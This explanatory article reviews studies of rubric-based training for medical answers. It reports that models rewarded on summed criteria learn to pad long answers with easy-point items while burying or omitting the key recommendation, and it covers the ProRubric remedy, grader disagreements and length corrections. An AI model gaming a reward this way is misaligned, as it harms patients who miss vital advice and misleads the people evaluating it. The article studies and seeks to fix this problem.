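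The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 0-to-100 scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning added 1.1, so the effects of deleting the advice and adding the test are no larger than the noise.

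An answer could therefore omit its main recommendation, name one more item, and still gain about 6 points, assuming the two effects add. Unrequested material that was correct and relevant added even more, 22.7 points.

These point values help explain what training does. Suppose a model can choose the right antibiotic only half the time but can always recommend fluids. Learning to choose better may be difficult, while adding a sentence about fluids earns 2 points immediately. With 20 or 30 criteria, the model can collect many such easy points before it has to learn anything difficult.

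### Other possible explanations

Answer length was an obvious possible cause. When the researchers halved the length limit, the average answer became 42% shorter, but the consensus score hardly changed (27.1 instead of 26.0). This doesn't completely rule out length, because the shorter answers still had about 6,800 characters, more than twice as many as before training.

Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no points for formatting or duplicates, and penalized needless tests. With these changes, the consensus score was 25.3. Giving the antibiotic 24 points instead of 8 would separate A from B, but a model could still earn the other 14 points without making the decision.

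The training data weren't the cause. When the researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate example answers from RubricHub instead of rewarding it for points, it scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria, well above the untrained model. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limited the damage. With the penalty at its strongest setting, the consensus score was 49.3, but the ordinary score rose only to 28.4, so the model had also learned less.

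Different graders gave very different estimates of the loss, although all of them found one.

| Grader | Untrained | Trained on added points | Trained with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (main results) | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |

The loss was only 8.2 points when graded by Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the grader used in training. Doubao-lite may give credit for a recommendation buried in a long answer where DeepSeek-V4-Pro does not. A developer who tested the model only with a grader from the same family as its training grader could easily underestimate the problem.

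### ProRubric

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups the criteria by phase of care. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes an answer fail that group regardless of what else the answer contains. The grader then gives one verdict per group.

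If group *k* has total weight *W*ₖ, and *q*ᵢ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the intended score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product is 1 only if the answer complies with every criterion in the group, so the value of each criterion depends on the others. When points are added, checking for pregnancy and kidney function always earns 6 points. If the check shares a 14-point group with the antibiotic, it earns 14 points when the antibiotic is right and nothing when it is wrong. The check is then worth an average of 1.4 points to a model that gets the antibiotic right 10% of the time, and 12.6 points to one that gets it right 90% of the time. A model therefore gains most by improving on a criterion when it already usually complies with the rest of the group.

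One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned its 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Example of what makes an answer fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | Presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Gives only harmless explanations |
| Expected examination and tests | 36 | Leaves out CT scans of both regions |
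| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon |

The emergency group carries only a quarter of the weight, so an answer that failed it but passed the other three would still score 174/233, or 0.75. The group also fails if the answer doesn't tell the patient to avoid eating and drinking, so an answer that sends the patient straight to hospital without saying this gets the same zero for the group as one that advises rest at home. The automatic checks confirm that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, but they don't check whether the descriptions are medically correct.

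### How much the grouping helped

The next table compares ProRubric with other ways of using the same criteria. All the results are for the smaller model.

| Reward used in training | Ordinary HealthBench score | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Added points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| All-or-nothing groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark from 1 to 10, original wording | 34.9 | 36.7 |
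| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |

Keeping the criteria's wording and changing only how the points combine recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that adding up points was part of the problem. But strict all-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem essential, because partial credit for each group and a single overall mark worked about as well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges this and suggests that the benefit comes from not rewarding each criterion separately. Overall marks aren't a reliable solution, however, since the small model that Liu and colleagues trained with them got worse on HealthBench.

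ProRubric also did more to remove the reward for padding than to penalize a missing decision. Under its scoring, naming an item added 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and a needless test lowered the score by 5.8. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2. One likely reason is that many of the original answers had already failed the relevant group, so the deletion couldn't reduce their points there any further.

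The content of the criteria also mattered. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With points simply added up, this raised the consensus score from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as large a gain as grouping the original criteria produced. With ProRubric, the score rose from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers don't count these results as part of their method because the new criterion closely resembles the consensus criteria. Even so, the results suggest that the original rubrics left something out as well as combining points poorly, which fits the explanation in the May 2026 study of rubric training.

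### Still below the untrained model

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that training on added points had lost, leaving the model 17.3 points below where it started. The larger model also stayed below its starting point, at 45.8 compared with 62.5.

ProRubric reduces the number of units that can offset one another from about 30 to at most five, but it still adds the group scores together, so an answer can make up for a missed group by including more material that completes another. Answers averaged about 9,800 characters.

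*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the shortfall as a trade-off, in which the untrained model's cautious answers do well on the consensus criteria but omit most of what the detailed criteria require. This is partly true, because a short answer can avoid burying the referral and still leave out useful advice. But improving one score doesn't require lowering the other, since the model trained on example answers scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria and about the same as ProRubric on the ordinary score (35.1 compared with 34.7). Training on example answers did, however, reduce the smaller model's MedQA exam score from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged at 65.1.

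It is unclear whether the ProRubric model gives better advice than the untrained one. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model in about two-thirds of the comparisons with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

Language models also produced both HealthBench scores. On the consensus criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored a macro-F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Its weakest theme was response complexity, where it scored 0.45 compared with the physicians' 0.57, which is a concern because the trained answers are so long. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, although using another model changed the result by less than two points.

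All three graders ranked the untrained model first, ProRubric second and added points last on the consensus criteria, so the order is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps. No clinician judged the trained models' answers, so we can't infer from the scores how many patients would miss the key advice or be harmed as a result.

### How length affects scores

Med Evidence Bench measured how much a longer answer gains by giving two models 284 short scenarios and 122 laboratory reports, each under three instructions. The first asked for a concise but complete interpretation, the second for an interpretation, and the third for a detailed interpretation. Median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max.

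Scores rose by about 0.058 on a scale of 0 to 1 for every additional 1,000 characters, so an answer 1,400 characters longer would gain about 0.08. These are mostly Chinese characters, which carry more information than English letters, so the figure doesn't apply to English answers. Padding doesn't account for all of the gain, because asking a model for detail changes what it includes as well as how much it writes.

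Zheng and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across all models and cases, the correlation between length and score was 0.056, rising to 0.212 after they accounted for differences between models and cases. Length may therefore matter less when comparing ordinary models than when training one to collect points.

### Correcting for length

HealthBench Professional bases its length adjustment on an estimate of how scores change when a model writes shorter or longer answers. Med Evidence Bench adapts this approach. If an answer without a safety-critical error has score *S* and length *L*, its adjusted score is

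$$S_{\text{adj}} = \max\bigl(0,\ S - \beta\,(L - L_0)\bigr)$$

Here *β* is the estimated gain per character, 0.0000575, and *L*₀ is the median length of the ten tested models' answers, which is 1,730 characters for laboratory reports. The score of an answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero.

| | Answer with more detail | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.400 | 0.350 |
| Length in characters | 3,730 | 1,230 |
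| Difference from the reference length | +2,000 | −500 |
| Adjustment | −0.115 | +0.029 |
| Adjusted score | 0.285 | 0.379 |

The shorter answer overtakes the longer one in this invented example. In the actual results, the correction did not change the ranking on laboratory reports. On the short scenarios, Kimi-K3 moved into second place as its score rose from 0.442 to 0.456, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407.

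*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* treats the length-adjusted scores only as a check on the main results. That seems right, because the formula deducts as much for 500 characters of repetition as for 500 characters explaining a dangerous interaction, and it corrects all ten models using a rate estimated from only two. It would also give a blank answer to a laboratory report a score of about 0.10, because the answer is 1,730 characters shorter than the reference. This hardly matters when comparing finished models, but it would be a serious flaw in a training reward.

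### When a longer answer is better care

More detail helps if it changes what the reader can safely do. In the urinary infection example, B's advice on when to seek help would improve A, because the woman needs to know what to do if the antibiotic doesn't work. A list of rare causes of painful urination probably wouldn't improve it. A doctor preparing for a difficult case might want that list, while a parent with a feverish baby first needs to know whether to go to hospital.

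How much detail an answer needs also depends on its purpose. On ResearchQA, a test of questions about the research literature, ProRubric scored slightly lower than added points (61.1 compared with 62.9), partly because it sometimes left out less common methods. Such omissions are a fault when someone has asked for a thorough review. The surgeons and family physicians who disagreed about the long answers in *CLR-voyance* also had different uses for the extra detail.

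A rubric can separate useful detail from padding better than a fixed penalty per character. It could require the main decision in the first sentences, as the haemophilia rubric does for calling for help, and penalize tests or treatments that the patient doesn't need. The rest of the answer could then be as long as the reader's task requires. A length correction would still help check whether one model scores higher mainly because it writes more.
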